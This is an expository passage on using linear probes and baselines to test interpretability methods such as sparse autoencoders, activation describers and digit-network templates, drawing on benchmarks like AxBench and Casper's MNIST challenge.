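In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether detectors could find a concept in text, for 500 concepts at each of four places in two language models. They took the concepts from the published descriptions of SAE latents, so the SAE had a latent that was supposed to detect each one. A language model wrote the examples, including difficult ones that used related words in a different sense.

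| Detector | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| SAE latent with the best score on labeled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts from the text, without the model | 0.914 |
| SAE latent with the concept's name | 0.695 |

The gap between 0.695 and 0.917 suggests that the SAE often had a latent that could detect the concept well, but a different latent had the matching description. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic descriptions, which tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract ideas.

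The word counts are a baseline, like the digit in the loop example. Their AUC was within 0.026 of the linear probe's, so on these texts a probe with an AUC of 0.94 gives little evidence that the language model represents the concept beyond the words in the text. The best SAE latent is hardly better than the word counts.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether better names for SAE latents would help. They treated each latent as a yes-or-no detector and matched it with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They evaluated the new names by steering: they fixed a latent at a high value and checked whether the model then wrote about the named concept. With the new names, SAEs steered almost as well as a standard fine-tuning method, but not as well as asking for the topic in the prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen also picked latents partly by their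 effect on the output, so the names do not explain the whole improvement. The study did not repeat AxBench's detection test, so it does not show that renamed latents can match probes at detecting concepts.

### Do better dictionaries close the gap?

The true features of a real network are unknown, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could score poorly because the labels are bad or because the network does not use the concepts being tested. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from known features. Linear probes detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88.

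In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) questioned what a good SAE score means by training SAEs on language-model activations while keeping important parts random. One version froze the dictionary directions at their random starting values, another froze the weights that determine when each latent responds, and a third let the directions move only slightly. On probing tasks that use a few latents, the partly random versions scored 0.69 and fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. On how easily a language model could describe the latents, they scored 0.87 and 0.90. A loop latent with a high score therefore needs to be compared with the best latent from a partly random SAE of the same size.

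Human labels allow a closer test in images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) compares latents with labels for birds' colors, patterns and shapes, and for objects in everyday scenes. An SAE may split one feature over several latents, so the method can combine up to three and counts the feature as present if any of them is active. For example, if 60 of 100 loops are in the upper half of the image and 40 are in the lower half, a latent for upper loops has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.75. Adding a latent for lower loops raises the F1 to 1.

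In experiments on the image network CLIP, combining latents improved the match, but every type of SAE still scored well below a linear probe. On digits, combining latents would also make a false match easier. Suppose an SAE has one latent for each of the digits 0, 6, 8 and 9. With the illustrative loop rates, the four together identify loops with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.86, or an F1 of 0.90, although none of them detects loops.

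Klotz and colleagues therefore added a test with pairs of edited images that differ in one feature, such as a bird with a plain breast and the same bird with a spotted one. If $I$ is the set of latents matched to the new feature, and $z_i$ is 1 when latent $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, the response for one pair is

$$\delta=\max_{i\in I}z_i^{\text{after}}-\max_{i\in I}z_i^{\text{before}} .$$

The average should be clearly positive for features the edit adds and negative for features it removes. The four digit latents would do poorly on this test if none of them responded when a researcher closed the top of a 4. The two kinds of evidence can conflict. For one common type of SAE, matches to the bird labels improved as the dictionary grew, but the response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Untrained SAEs scored near zero on the edits, but on birds, trained and untrained SAEs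 scored almost the same on two popular measures of how consistently a latent responds.

A probe can predict a property well even when no single latent matches that property. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted, with an AUC of 0.925, how badly the model would misjudge a particle's direction, but no single latent passed the study's tests for this property. The information may have been spread over many latents or contained in the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reproduce.

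### Systems that describe activations in words

Some recent systems give activations from one language model, the target, to a second model, the describer, which answers questions about them in ordinary sentences. The describer may be a copy of the target. Its answers are more flexible than a list of latents, but it can produce a plausible answer from its training rather than from the activations.

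Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such systems on questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. As a baseline, they gave the model the text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better system and the baseline both averaged 64%. With another model of the same size, the baseline led 68% to 61%.

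They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the target's input text from its activations and answered the same questions from the reconstruction. This again gave an average of 64%. A describer could therefore succeed by recovering the input and explaining that, rather than anything the target computed from it. The experiment shows that these questions cannot rule this out, but it does not prove that describers work this way.

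To separate what the target knew from what the describers knew, Li and colleagues trained the target on biographies of invented people with invented attributes. Neither describer identified any attribute correctly. When the describers were trained on such biographies too, they averaged 24% and 35% accuracy. But they did just as well (27% and 37%) on activations from a target that had never learned the facts, so the answers probably came from the describers. All these tests used fairly small models, and larger describers might behave differently.

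A linear probe is a useful check here because it starts with no knowledge of the world. A describer of the digit network might correctly report a loop because it identified the image as a 0 and had already learned that 0s have loops. Tests on open 6s and closed 4s would reveal this, but they would not catch a describer that reconstructs the whole image and then looks for a loop in it. Such a describer could be right even about an untrained network, so its answers would not show that the digit network represents loops.

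### A worked case: templates for whole digits

In *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, Anthropic's interpretability team describes trying to find features in simple MNIST networks. The networks had one to three fully connected layers with 16 to 64 neurons each. The team applied dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, to the networks' activations.

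The team found that the networks had templates for whole digits. A network could use several templates for each digit to cover the different ways of writing it. The team found no features for parts of digits, such as edges, lines and loops in different positions, although it had seemed possible that the networks would combine such features to recognize a digit. A template for 0 also raised the network's score for 0, which Anthropic considers the best evidence that the features were real.

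The team had hoped that the reconstruction error would level off beyond a certain number of features, which would suggest that the network has about that many, but it found no such point. An accurate reconstruction needed either almost as many features as there were images or many active features for each image. The templates might therefore be clusters of similar images rather than features that the network uses. The result also comes from networks without attention, so it may not apply to a vision transformer.

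An explanation system could mislabel a template for 0 as a loop detector, because the images that activate it most strongly would all be 0s, nearly all with a closed loop. The table compares such a template, which responds to every 0 and almost nothing else, with a perfect loop detector. The AUCs follow from the illustrative loop rates, assuming that 1s have no loops.

| Test images | Template for 0 | Loop detector |
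|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of 0s and 1s | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| All digits | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Only 0s, closed against open | about 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Only 4s, closed against open | about 0.5 | 1.00 |

The template passes the naive test with 0s and 1s and fails the others. Its score within the 0s is slightly above chance because a gap removes some of the ink the template matches. If a gap lowers the match by 2 pixels, and other differences between 0s have a standard deviation of 20 pixels, the AUC is about 0.53. Removing 2 pixels from the edge of the stroke, without opening the loop, would lower the match by the same amount, so the template responds to the amount of matching ink and not to whether the loop is closed.

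A probe on all the templates is harder to interpret. If each digit had only one template, the probe could do no better than the digit baseline of 0.91. But Anthropic found several templates per digit, and one could fit closed 4s and another open 4s. The probe could then tell closed 4s from open ones without any general loop feature. Training it on 4s and testing it on 2s or 6s would check for this, because templates for 4s should not help with other digits.

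Some systems describe parts of digits. In *Why Does It Look There?*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) group the internal features of a ResNet-50 into 32 clusters and track which of them gain importance during training. They attribute the network's recognition of 7s to five clusters, including a horizontal stroke at the upper center and a diagonal stroke at the lower center. According to their explanation, the network learns to tell 7s from 6s because 6s lack these strokes.

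Independent labels could test these names. A program could mark which images have a horizontal stroke at the upper center and check whether the cluster appears in the same images. Many 5s have such a stroke, so if the cluster encodes the stroke, it should appear in those 5s too. If it appears in 7s with or without the stroke and not in 5s, "part of a 7" would be a better name.

### A network with a known answer

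Nobody knows which features an ordinary digit network has learned, so the results of loop probes on it can't be checked against a known answer. In 2023, the researcher Stephen Casper published a challenge that allowed this check. Casper trained a small convolutional network to sort MNIST digits into two groups by a secret rule. He gave contestants the network and one image of a 1 as a hint, and told them that the rule was simple and that the network followed it on 95.58% of the test images.

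The winning solution started from the layer of 200 neurons before the output. Plotted along the two directions of greatest variation in that layer, the images formed a V. Images at one end resembled the 1 in the hint, and those at the other end resembled the same 1 with dark and light swapped. The proposed rule subtracts a uniform gray from the hint image, multiplies the result by each image pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. Images with a very high or very low total belong to one group, and those in between belong to the other. The rule matched the network's answers on 96.2% of the images, and Casper confirmed that it was correct.

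The solvers also claimed that 48 neurons responded to similarity with the 1, 31 responded to similarity with its negative, and 121 did nothing. They tested this by replacing each neuron's activation with its activation for another image that should have the same effect according to their explanation. The network's answers stayed the same in 93–94% of cases.

Probes for familiar features could easily mislead in such a network. The total depends on where the ink is, and so do the digit and the presence of a loop. Neither of these features is part of the rule, but a probe for "is a 1" would probably score well, and one for loops might also beat chance, because a 0 has most of its ink away from the central stroke of a 1. The solvers had to guess the right quantity before they could test it, and the hint helped them guess it.

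### What probes cannot check

A probe can test a description on an explanation system's list, but it cannot show that the list is complete. Korznikov and colleagues measured completeness on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. Testing their names would have shown that many were correct, but not that most of the features were missing.

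A probe can show that an SAE has missed information about a particular feature, such as loops. The researcher subtracts the SAE's approximation from the activations and trains a probe to detect loops from what remains. If the probe succeeds, the SAE has missed some of the information about loops. If it fails, the SAE may still have missed other features, since each one needs its own test.

Probes can't test for unnamed features, because training a probe requires labels, and labeling requires a definition. Network Dissection has the same limit. A unit that responds to something not included in Broden scores badly, however consistent it is. "Resembles this particular 1 or its negative" was a simple feature, but nobody would have listed it as a property of handwriting. A network may also use combinations of pixels for which people have no concept.

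A probe also cannot distinguish between two feature names that give the same labels on every test image. Telling them apart requires images whose labels differ under the two names, and someone has to think of the second name before looking for those images.
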